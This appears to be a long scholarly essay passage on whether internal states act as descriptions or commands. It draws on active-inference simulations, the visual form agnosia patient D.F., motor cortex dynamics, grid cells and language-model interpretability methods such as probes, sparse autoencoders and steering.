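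Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One group of agents chose actions they expected to lead to a rising concentration, which they preferred. A second group chose actions they expected to learn the most from. A third combined these aims, as in active inference, and a fourth acted at random. The researchers then placed each agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps to approach. All the agents used the combined method in this test, so any differences came from the models they had learned. In a separate test after 4,000 steps of learning, the researchers counted the agents that failed to get at least 50 units closer.

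| Method during learning | Accuracy of the model | Approach to the source | Failures after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | Lowest | Little better than with no learning | 36% |
| Information only | Highest | Improved with learning | None |
| Random | About as high | Improved with learning | None |
| Goals and information | In between | Consistently close, after the least learning | None |

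Tschantz and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model with one that had learned from unlimited experience. They examined one of the failed agents, whose model wrongly favored tumbling over running even when the concentration was rising, so the agent kept tumbling and never corrected the error. Yet agents that pursued only goals predicted the results of their own chosen actions most accurately.

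In Tschantz and colleagues' study, it was efficient to ignore irrelevant facts, but being wrong about a relevant one was disastrous. The agents that combined both aims learned less about most actions, but they learned more than any other group about what happens when a bacterium runs while the concentration is rising, which mattered most for reaching the source. The most accurate models also led agents to the source, though they took more experience to learn. These results don't justify the stronger conclusion Tschantz and colleagues draw, that a model can support successful behaviour because it departs from an accurate picture of the world.

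The researchers also count the agents' preference for rising concentrations as a misrepresentation, because the agents "believe" that such observations are more likely than they really are. But if P is a preference, as Smith and colleagues argue, it isn't false, just as a desire for food isn't false when the kitchen is empty.

The agents learned a description of what their actions do, much like Toto's map, while a separate term specified their preferences. The model was "action-oriented" because it was most detailed where the agents' goals led them. When the researchers reversed the preference before learning, the agents with goals learned more about running down the gradient instead. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model might be better if an agent's goals changed after learning, but they did not test this.

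### Whether the model represents anything

Gładziejewski has argued that the generative models in predictive processing are structural representations, which work like maps. *Two open questions in the reformist agenda* (Alegiani, Marraffa and Vistarini, 2023) describes Clark's dispute with the "conservative" view that brains use rich models that reconstruct their surroundings. Clark's "radical" alternative is that brains mostly use action-oriented representations that are quick and take little computation. One of his reasons is that a predictive model is better if it is accurate without being complex.

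Alegiani and colleagues object that conservatives also think models exist to guide action, and that Clark does not clearly explain why his computationally simpler states still count as representations. They are also puzzled that he treats rich models as unnecessary for much of what we do, but says they make the simpler strategies possible.

The simulated bacteria suggest that a model can be both simple and map-like. Their model has only two states and doesn't include the source's location. But it passes Gładziejewski's test, because an agent's success depends on whether its stored probabilities match the actual effects of running and tumbling. Clark could use this answer, though it would bring him closer to the conservatives.

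Enactivists draw a different conclusion from the same mathematics. *A tale of two densities* argues that philosophers have misunderstood generative models by confusing active inference with theories centred on the brain, and that active inference is really "enactive inference". *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* distinguishes the realist view that the system itself has the model's properties from the view that the model is only a tool for scientists. The second view is a serious possibility because the mathematics applies so widely. As Yon and colleagues point out, one can show that even a birch tree behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings.

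The realist view is correct for the simulated bacteria, because the program stores the probabilities and uses them to choose each action. This does not show that the view is correct for living things. Tschantz and colleagues do not offer their program as a realistic account of bacteria, and a real bacterium might climb a chemical gradient without storing any probabilities.

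## What recordings and lesions show about the brain

Neuroscientists infer what a brain's states represent from recordings, the effects of damage, and the effects of stimulating cells. They cannot directly read out what a brain stores, as a researcher can by reading a simulated bacterium's program.

### A patient who could post a card but not report the slot

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman known as D.F. According to *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), she could still see colours and textures afterwards but could no longer identify even simple geometric figures by shape, a condition called visual form agnosia.

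In the best-known test, D.F. faced an upright disc with a large slot set at different angles. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, says that D.F.'s reports of the slot's angle had little or no relation to its actual angle. Yet she could put her hand or a card through the slot without difficulty, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it started moving. Her grip also opened to fit a block when she picked it up, but she could not show the block's width with her finger and thumb. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, concluded that the brain uses one set of neural machinery to perceive such qualities and another to control skilled movements that depend on them.

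Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, compared D.F. with ten healthy women of about her age. Each posted a card 32 times in each of four viewing conditions, and the researchers measured the card's angle 2 centimetres before it reached the slot. D.F. never failed to post the card, and her errors were not significantly larger than the other women's. In another task, she had to hold the card beside the slot at the same angle. Hesse and Schenk compared her average error x with the healthy women's using

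t = (x − M) / (s√(1 + 1/n)),

where M is the healthy women's mean error, s is its standard deviation and n is their number. The result was t = 13.7, which puts D.F. about 14 standard deviations above the mean.

Milner and Goodale attribute the difference to two pathways that begin in the primary visual cortex. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movement, and the ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and supports recognition, memory and conscious perception. D.F.'s poisoning destroyed a shape-processing area of the ventral stream on both sides of her brain. R.V., a patient with parietal damage, showed the opposite pattern. She could tell irregular objects apart but put her fingers in the wrong places when picking them up.

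Milner defines the streams largely by the "consumers" of their outputs, a term Millikan also uses. The dorsal stream has direct connections to structures that control the eyes and limbs. The ventral stream has few or none, and connects instead with areas involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour. On this account, many dorsal states are good candidates for action-oriented representations, while ventral states are more action-neutral. D.F.'s brain had information about the slot that she could use to turn her hand but not to describe the slot.

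Her abilities were also less flexible than a healthy person's. When she had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped opening, she succeeded on about half the trials, and nearly all her errors were off by about 90 degrees. She seems to have lined the object up with one edge of the opening without combining the two edges into a shape.

### What the posting task measures

The early studies drew conclusions about D.F. without comparing her with healthy people of her age. Jarrett (2012), in *Doubts cast on the influential dual-stream theory of visual processing*, describes how Marc Himmelbach and colleagues later gave the same tests to 20 healthy women. D.F. was impaired at reaching and grasping too, compared with these women. Whitwell and colleagues accept that she posted cards slightly but significantly less well, and that her dorsal stream is also damaged. They reply that the gap between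 her perceptual judgements and her movements is still far larger than in healthy people. The dissociation between perception and action therefore still holds, but D.F. can no longer show what an intact dorsal stream does alone.

Researchers also disagree about how long the dorsal stream can hold information. When experimenters removed a block and asked D.F. two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer matched its width. Milner and Goodale inferred that the dorsal stream guides only immediate movements, and that delayed movements need the ventral stream. But in Hesse and Schenk's experiment, D.F. posted the card normally after three seconds without vision. She did worse than healthy people after a delay only when the surroundings stayed visible, apparently because they could use the surroundings as landmarks and she could not. The grasping test had also required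 her to mime, which she finds difficult even when the object is still there.

A more basic criticism is that people may not need to see a slot's orientation to post a card through it. People usually judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones, a bias called the oblique effect. Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, found this bias when healthy people matched a card to a slot, but not when they posted it. If posting used orientation information from the dorsal stream, Milner and Goodale's theory would predict the bias after a delay, when the ventral stream takes over, but it did not appear then either. Hesse and colleagues concluded that people post a card by keeping its edges clear of the edges of the slot.

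If so, the state that guided D.F.'s hand may have represented the distances between the edges rather than the slot's orientation, and the card would still have ended up at the right angle. The lesion shows that D.F. could post a card without whatever she needed to report the angle, but it does not show that the same content was present in one pathway and missing from the other.

### Clark on conscious vision

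In *Visual experience and motor action*, Clark (2001) takes the evidence for two pathways as a reason to separate conscious vision from the control of movement. He criticises what he calls the Assumption of Experience-Based Control, the view that the contents of conscious vision typically guide our finely tuned movements in real time. If Milner and Goodale are right, the brain guides such movements with resources other than the contents of conscious vision.

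In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, Clark (2002) applies a related argument to sensorimotor theories of perception, which hold that seeing is a skilled activity of exploring the world and that what a person experiences depends on how sensations change with movement. Clark accepts much of this but thinks that the most developed versions, by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, risk "sensorimotor chauvinism" by tying experience too closely to low-level details of our bodies and senses. He proposes instead that conscious vision is linked most closely to knowledge and reasoning, and only indirectly to the details of eye and hand movements.

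This is consistent with his earlier attack on dividing the mind into perception, cognition and action. He was objecting to a series of stages, each passing its results to the next, whereas the two visual pathways run side by side and both contribute to behaviour. The evidence is harder to reconcile with his suggestion that truly action-neutral representations may come only with a rich public language, because monkeys also have a ventral stream, and it connects with memory more than with movement.

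Briscoe and Schwenkler, in *Conscious Vision in Action*, object that conscious vision contributes significantly to programming movements, especially those that need deliberate attention. D.F.'s case shows that a person can shape a grasp without consciously seeing the object's shape, but a healthy person may normally use both conscious and unconscious vision. D.F.'s failures with the T-shaped opening give the objection some support, because they suggest that the ventral stream usually helps to guide such a movement. They are weaker evidence about consciousness, since some ventral stream processing may be unconscious.

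### Two reaches prepared at once

In *Neural Correlates of Reaching Decisions in Dorsal Premotor Cortex* (2005), Paul Cisek and John Kalaska tested whether the brain prepares to reach only after choosing a target. They recorded cells in monkeys' dorsal premotor cortex during a reaching task. A red and a blue target appeared in different directions and then vanished. After a delay, a coloured cue showed which target was correct, and the monkey waited for a later signal to move.

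During the first delay, cells that preferred each of the two directions were active. Once the colour cue appeared, activity rose in the cells that preferred the correct direction and fell in the others. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the brain had prepared two possible reaches before it had the information to choose between them.

In 2007, Cisek proposed the affordance competition hypothesis, which holds that the brain uses visual information to specify several available actions in parallel. These actions compete within the same areas that will control the movement, and information about rewards, goals and rules from regions such as the basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex biases the competition. In this account, specifying an action and selecting it are different processes that overlap in time and place.

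In *Choosing Goals, Not Rules* (2011), Christian Klaes and colleagues addressed whether the cells were only storing where the targets had been. They showed monkeys a single cue and told them only later whether to reach towards it or in the opposite direction. When the monkeys had no strong preference, activity in premotor and parietal cortex reflected both possible reaches. A memory of the cue alone would not explain the activity for the opposite reach, which was towards a place where nothing had appeared.

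Another worry is that researchers usually average over many trials. If a monkey planned to reach left on half the trials and right on the rest, the average would look like two plans at once. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (2018), Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller recorded many cells together so that they could examine individual trials, and reported that the activity looked like a plan for one reach at a time. So there is good evidence that premotor cortex specifies movements before the animal knows which one it will need, but it is less certain that premotor cortex holds two plans at once.

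Even if it does, the two specifications are not obviously commands. The monkey is supposed to make only one of the reaches, so nothing has gone wrong if it never makes the other. Before the colour cue, the activity is more like the robot Toto's records of which movements lead where, because it describes a reach the monkey could make. After the cue, activity in some of the same cells helps bring about the chosen reach, so it is a much better candidate for a command. The direction of a state may depend on the stage of the decision as well as on which cells are active, just as a grocery list's direction depends on who is using it.

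### The dispute over motor cortex

Commands should be easiest to find in motor cortex, the area most directly involved in producing voluntary movement. In a study published in 1982, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues trained monkeys to move a handle from a central point towards one of eight lights. About three quarters of the motor cortex cells they analysed fired at rates that varied smoothly with the direction of movement. The firing rate was roughly

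f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of movement, θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, b is its average rate and k is the size of the variation.

Suppose b = 30 and k = 20 spikes per second, and the cell prefers movements straight ahead. It fires 50 times a second when the hand moves ahead and 10 times when it moves back, but 30 times whether the hand moves left or right, so one cell's firing rate leaves the direction ambiguous. Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each cell an arrow in its preferred direction, made the arrow longer the more the cell fired above its average, and added the arrows together. The sum, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction the monkey's hand moved.

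*Mental Rotation of the Neuronal Population Vector* (1989) used this method with a monkey that had to move at 90 degrees to the direction of a light. The vector first pointed roughly towards the light and then rotated to the direction of the coming movement. A researcher who looked only at the beginning might say that the cells described the light's position, and one who looked only at the end might say that they commanded a movement.

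The cells' activity also varies with force, speed and posture. Stephen Scott and John Kalaska found in 1997 that many cells changed their tuning when monkeys moved their hands along similar paths with their elbows raised. This is hard to explain if each cell simply represents a direction of hand movement, and easier to explain if the cells help produce the muscle activity that each posture requires.

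Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues argued in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012) that researchers should stop looking for the movement parameter that each cell represents. They treated motor cortex as a dynamical system, in which the present activity largely determines what comes next:

r′ = F(r) + u.

Here r is the list of all the cells' firing rates, r′ is how they are changing, F is a rule that depends on the connections between cells, and u is input from elsewhere. They found that during a reach, the activity briefly rotated through a space with one dimension for each of its main patterns, even though reaching is not a rhythmic movement. The simplest rotation is

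x′ = −ωy, y′ = ωx,

where x and y are two patterns of activity and ω is the speed of rotation. Once preparation has set the starting values of x and y, the equations produce the rest, and muscles can combine the rising and falling signals to move the arm. An individual cell may be tuned to direction at one moment and have a different tuning shortly afterwards, because different reaches start the system in different states.

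In 2014, Matthew Kaufman, Churchland, Stephen Ryu and Shenoy proposed an explanation for why preparatory activity does not move the arm. Suppose two cells drive a muscle equally, so that its input is r₁ + r₂. If their rates change from 20 and 20 to 30 and 10, the cells have entered a new state but the muscle's input is still 40. If the second cell's rate then also rises to 30, the input rises to 60 and the muscle contracts. Preparation can therefore set up a movement through changes that cancel out at the muscle.

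Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues (2019) object that the method used to find rotations will also find them if cells merely respond one after another. If they are right, a rotating pattern does not show that current activity generates later activity. But the more general claim does not depend on rotations, because a system that produces movements in different directions will usually have parts whose activity varies with direction, whether or not those parts represent direction.

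The recordings support the view that activity during a reach is a control process, and they give little reason to assign each cell its own content. They are still compatible with directive representations of a whole reach. If one prepared state brings the hand to the same target through different muscle activity when the arm is loaded or the elbow is raised, the state meets Ward's criterion, even if no cell in it represents a direction. Churchland and Shenoy's equations describe how such a state would work, but they do not show whether it has a satisfaction condition.

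### Grid cells and the consequences of movement

The entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected with the hippocampus, contains grid cells. Their activity is also related to movement, but it is much easier to interpret as a description of the world. As an animal moves around an open space, each grid cell fires at places that form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module have shifted copies of the same pattern. The size and orientation of the pattern differ between modules.

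Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, tried to derive this pattern from what an animal needs. If it steps north, east and then south, it should be able to work out that a step west will take it home, even if it has never taken that route. They therefore required the code to have a fixed rule for each movement that works from every position. Let g(x) be the list of firing rates at position x. For each movement Δx there must be a matrix T(Δx), a table of numbers that converts one list of rates into another, such that

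g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

for every x. Suppose two quantities, cos θ and sin θ, encode which way an animal is facing. A left turn of 90 degrees always changes the pair (c, s) into (−s, c), whatever the starting direction. A single cell whose rate was the square of the distance from a wall would fail the test. A step of one metre away from the wall would multiply its rate by 4 if the animal started at one metre, but by 2.25 if it started at two.

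The requirement implies that every cell's activity is a constant plus a sum of waves across the floor. Most such sums look like meaningless blotches, so Dorrell and colleagues added further constraints and looked for the best code that met them all:

- **Firing rates are limited and cannot be negative.** A single wave dips below zero. Adding a constant would fix this, but it would use up firing without helping to tell places apart. It is better to add further waves that fill in the troughs, and the result is a regular lattice of peaks.
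- **A population of cells can use only a limited number of waves.** Cells can share the same waves if their patterns are shifted copies of one another, which produces a module.
- **Places that are far apart and often visited matter most.** This favours waves that are neither too long to vary within the area the animal visits nor so short that they separate places it has no need to distinguish. A hexagonal lattice fits the most waves into this range.
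- **Different places need clearly different codes.** Waves whose frequencies have simple ratios, such as 3 to 2, often repeat together and make places hard to tell apart. This favours several modules whose frequencies are not related in this way.

Computer simulations produced several modules of cells with roughly hexagonal firing patterns. Earlier theories had shown that hexagonal grids encode position efficiently, but they assumed a grid-like code from the start. They also did not easily explain why the grids in a module line up, since alignment is a disadvantage if the code is used only to read off position. This alignment is the best reason to think that the consequences of movement affect the code.

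Dorrell and colleagues call the code "actionable", but it is not action-oriented in Clark's sense because it does not specify a response. The firing rates indicate where the animal is, and the matrices give the result of any step it might take, whether it is looking for food or running away. So requiring the code to support action leads here to a fairly action-neutral description. The derivation shows that such a code would be a good one, but not that circuits in the brain apply anything like the matrices.

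There is separate evidence that the brain uses movement to keep the code up to date. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe the grid system as a reference frame that the animal updates as it moves. They note that grid cell activity can appear before an animal has ever navigated, and suggest that action then aligns it with the world. The system may also encode more than space. When rats held down a lever to raise or lower a tone to a target pitch, some cells with grid-like or place-like activity in space also fired at particular pitches.

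An animal that tracks its position by its own movements gradually accumulates errors. Kiah Hardcastle, Surya Ganguli and Lisa Giocomo (2015) found that grid cells' firing drifted further out of place the longer an animal went without contact with a wall, and that another contact corrected it. The grid changed to match the world, as one would expect of a description, and this is better evidence about direction of fit than the hexagonal pattern of the cells' firing.

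### Movement signals throughout the brain

Most of these studies recorded from one or two areas that the researchers chose in advance. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, reported recordings of 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible, and for long runs of trials it was more likely to appear on one side, so the mouse could also use what it had learned about which side to expect.

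Signals about the patch appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then spread to areas of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up and reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. In a companion study of the same mice, signals about which side was more likely appeared in at least a fifth of the areas, from early visual areas to motor areas.

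These results are evidence against the idea that each brain area serves perception, thought or action alone. The process still has some order, since the visual signals began in the visual areas. The results also don't show that nearly every area helps to control the wheel, because a mouse that is about to turn it may also shift its weight or become more alert, and a copy of the motor command may reach areas that play no part in producing the movement.

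The task also shows why correlations don't settle what a signal represents. If a mouse always turned the wheel correctly, a signal that matched the patch's position would match the movement just as well. Researchers can separate the two by looking at mistakes. Suppose the patch is on the left, the mouse responds as if it were on the right, and a certain cell behaves as it usually does when the mouse responds that way. The cell's activity follows the choice and not the patch. It could be part of a command, but it could also be part of a false description that the patch was on the right, since the mouse would have acted on that description.

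### What stimulation adds

Stimulating cells shows whether their activity affects behaviour, which recording alone cannot do. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome reported an experiment in which monkeys watched moving dots and indicated the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. When the researchers passed a weak current through a group of cells in visual area MT that responded most strongly to one direction, the monkeys chose the target for that direction more often. In 2002 Michael Graziano, Charlotte Taylor and Tirin Moore reported that stimulating certain places in motor and premotor cortex for half a second moved a monkey's hand to a particular position, wherever the hand started. At one site, the hand closed and moved to the mouth, and the mouth opened.

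Both experiments changed what the monkeys did, but most neuroscientists would say that the first changed what the monkeys seemed to see and the second made them move. One reason is that MT is farther from the muscles. Another is that the current in MT had much the same effect as adding more dots that moved in the preferred direction. If the experimenters swapped the targets' meanings and retrained the monkeys, the same current should produce the opposite eye movement, whereas a command to look left would still make the monkeys look left. A state that keeps its relation to the dots while its effect on behaviour changes is probably a description.

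This kind of test narrows the possibilities, but it depends on a theory about how a representation's use determines its content. The movements that Graziano and colleagues evoked seem to meet Ward's criterion for a command, since different muscle activity brought the hand to the same place. But muscles that pull against each other like springs can also bring an arm to one position from many starting points. Someone who doubts that a spring represents its resting length will want evidence that the brain treats a misplaced hand as an error to correct, for example by finding another route when something blocks the arm.

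Lesions have a similar limitation. D.F.'s injury shows that reporting a slot's angle depends on brain tissue that is largely unnecessary for posting a card through the slot. But the injury doesn't show whether the surviving pathway represents the slot's angle for a motor system to use or directly controls how the hand turns, since either would let her post the card.

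## Reading a network's features by what activates them and by what they cause

Lesions and electrical stimulation are imprecise ways to change a brain, and neuroscientists can record only some of its cells. Researchers who study a language model can record every number it computes and change any of them exactly, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent. They can look at which inputs activate an internal state or at how changing that state affects the output. These two methods often give different answers.

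### Activity vectors, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activity vector, for every token. The model turns the last layer's vector for the latest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vectors in some layer carry information about whether a sentence is in the past tense. She can label a few thousand sentences, record a vector h for each, and train a linear probe, which computes

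w · h + b

and answers "past" if the result is positive. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the information is present, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. Two numbers in a vector are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing that number does not change the output.

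A probe can also find only what someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers adopted them partly because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that converts an activity vector x into a much longer list a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁),
x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ is close to x, while the function σ keeps most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature. The vector for a word in a match report might be a large amount of a "baseball" feature plus a little of a "past tense" feature.

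Each feature has an encoder side, which determines when it is active, and a decoder side, which is the direction it adds to the vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating, and treats the whole autoencoder as a set of linear probes without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask another language model what those texts have in common.

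Researchers find out what a feature does by intervening on it. They can set its strength to zero, which is called ablation, or increase its strength while the model writes, which is one form of steering. They can also steer without an autoencoder by subtracting the model's average activity on one kind of answer from its average activity on another and adding the difference to the model's activity.

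In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used an autoencoder to interpret a steering vector, a difference between activations. The autoencoder gave almost the same features for a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, as for a vector of zeros. The strongest feature had a strength of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector. One reason is that the constants in the encoder compensate for background activity that is always present in the model, but subtracting the activations had removed that background. Another is that strengths cannot be negative, so the autoencoder cannot show that a vector suppresses a feature. Researchers can therefore get a meaningless reading of a vector that steers a model when they interpret it with a tool trained on the model's ordinary activity.

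### Four aspects of use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, offer a way to compare these methods. They separate four things that researchers might mean when they say that an internal state represents something:

- **It carries information** if it depends statistically on that thing.
- **The information is useful** if it is relevant to the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze has no use for details of the walls' texture, unless it might climb out.
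- **The format is usable** if other parts of the system could extract the information. Signals from the retina contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing.
- **The state is actually used** if it affects later processing or behaviour.

They group these aspects into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation. At Level 2, the information must also be useful or in a usable format. At Level 3, the system must use the state. They place linear decoding at Level 2, because whoever trains a probe assumes that a certain property matters and that a weighted sum is a realistic way to extract it. They place interventions on language models at Level 3. The other common methods can be classified in the same way:

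| Method | What it tests | Aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the texts that activate a feature | What the feature responds to | Information |
| Linear probe | Whether a weighted sum can extract a chosen property | Information in a usable format |
| Ablation | Whether removing an active feature changes the output | Actual use |
| Steering | What the output would be if the feature were stronger | Possible effects |

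Steering is harder to interpret than ablation. If a researcher activates a feature in a text where it would normally be inactive, the result shows how the feature can affect the rest of the model, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

Baker and colleagues also warn that finding a state's causal role does not settle its content. For example, biologists still disagree about whether the frog's optic tectum represents food or small moving objects. Knowing that a state is actually used also does not show whether it is a description or a command, since beliefs and intentions would both be representations at Level 3.

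### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. This distinction looks closer to the one between descriptions and commands.

Both definitions start with a list of tokens, L, for each feature. To build this list, Arad and colleagues take the direction that the feature adds to the activity vector and apply the model's final step to it, as though it had come from the last layer. This technique is called the logit lens. L contains the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

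The input score compares L with the tokens that activate the feature. From up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, the researchers take the token where it is most active. If T is the set of these tokens, then

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly increase the feature's strength. They find the token from L that now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token, and compute

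P = (1 − r/V) p,

where r is its rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The vocabulary is so large that r/V is tiny for any likely token, so a high score is roughly the probability that the token has gained.

Two of their features show the contrast. One is most active on words such as "primary", and its list consists of forms of the same word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it moderately had no clear effect on the text. The other feature's list consists of forms of "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81, so steering with it made a word for hair by far the most likely continuation of "In my experience,". With the right amount of steering, the model completed "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but with too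 much, it wrote "hair" repeatedly.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from every layer of two Google models, Gemma-2 2B (2,600 features) and Gemma-2 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both. Few features in any layer scored high on both. One of these had "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

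A low input score means only that the words that activate a feature are not the words on its list. The feature may still respond to a definite pattern in the text. For example, a feature that was active after "she combed her" and promoted "hair" would have an input score of zero.

### Steering before and after selection

The researchers then tested whether output scores help people choose features to steer with. They steered the model with each feature as it continued 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens, and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. They excluded steering strengths that produced more than three of these tokens per text, since these strengths tended to produce mere repetition. Without selection, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same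 number of features at random made no significant difference. Keeping only features from late layers gave an average of about 0.8, so choosing a late layer accounts for only part of the improvement.

This test is not very independent of the score, because both measure whether a feature produces tokens from its own list. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a better test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. These are the results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

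| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as Wu's team reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

LoRA trains a small number of extra weights on examples of the concept. Prompting simply tells the model to include it.

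Selection clearly helps, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe. That figure is relative to the scores that Wu's team reported. Arad's own runs without selection scored higher than Wu's, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Compared with Arad's own runs, selection improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The averages with selection also leave out concepts whose features failed the test.

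### Describing a feature by its effects

A label based only on the texts that activate a feature may also be a poor guide to what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares these labels with two alternatives, both of which a language model writes from a set of tokens. The first uses the tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature, and the second uses the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature.

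The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and some that should not, and the researchers checked whether the first group activated it more. In the output test, the model being studied wrote one set of texts while the researchers amplified the feature, and two more sets while they amplified two other features. A judge then had to pick the set that fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

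Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from effects on the output test. For one group of Gemma-2 features, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with the usual labels, and 56 and 55 per cent with the two alternatives. Labels that combined all the information generally did best on both tests.

Describing a feature accurately can require knowing both what activates it and what it causes. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest that it promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars. In a sample of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the label based on activation and the label based on effects were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one label was more general than the other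 or each described a different aspect of the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used features' effects to find inputs that activate them. They studied "dead" features, which no text in a large collection activates, and built prompts from each feature's output tokens. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features sampled from the main vector that passes between layers, but only 9 per cent of those sampled from a component within the layers. However, the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and most of the successful prompts were just the marker that begins every text followed by a single token. The result shows that many of these features can be active, but not that their output-based labels correctly describe what activates them.

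### When activation does predict effects

Arad and colleagues concluded that knowing which inputs activate a feature is of little help in choosing features for steering. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported a result that qualifies this conclusion. They labelled features with the topic tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, a feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They ignored rare tags, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

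With features from several of the forums, steering scored close to LoRA on AxBench, though still below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so part of the gain probably came from the concepts being simpler to write about. But steering almost caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which simpler concepts alone would not explain. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers stopped using the output score.

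The two findings are compatible because the teams measured activation differently. Arad and colleagues' input score compares single tokens, and a feature that is active on the word "primary" may have little to do with the topic of a text. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that stay active throughout texts on one topic. A state that persists through a discussion of baseball plausibly also helps the model continue that discussion.

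Even so, such a correlation does not generally predict what an intervention will do. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a model has a 0.349 probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". They ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd, which had been suppressing the answer, raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activity vectors much less than removing the top feature did.

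Guo and colleagues prove that, without restrictive assumptions about the model, data on ordinary activity cannot determine the effect of a change that the data never include. A model's gradient provides what is missing. If F(h) is the output and Δ is a small change to the activity h, then

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h),

where ∇F(h) lists how sensitive the output is to each number in h. In tests on four models, this formula correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where there was any effect. Predictions from probes were right in 17 to 35 per cent.

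The probes read only the last token's vector, and many features were active only on earlier tokens. In those cases the probe predicted no change, which the researchers counted as an error, so the low figure for probes does not mean that they usually predicted a change in the wrong direction. The gradient's predictions were badly wrong for most features when the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest recorded strength.

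### Whether output features are commands

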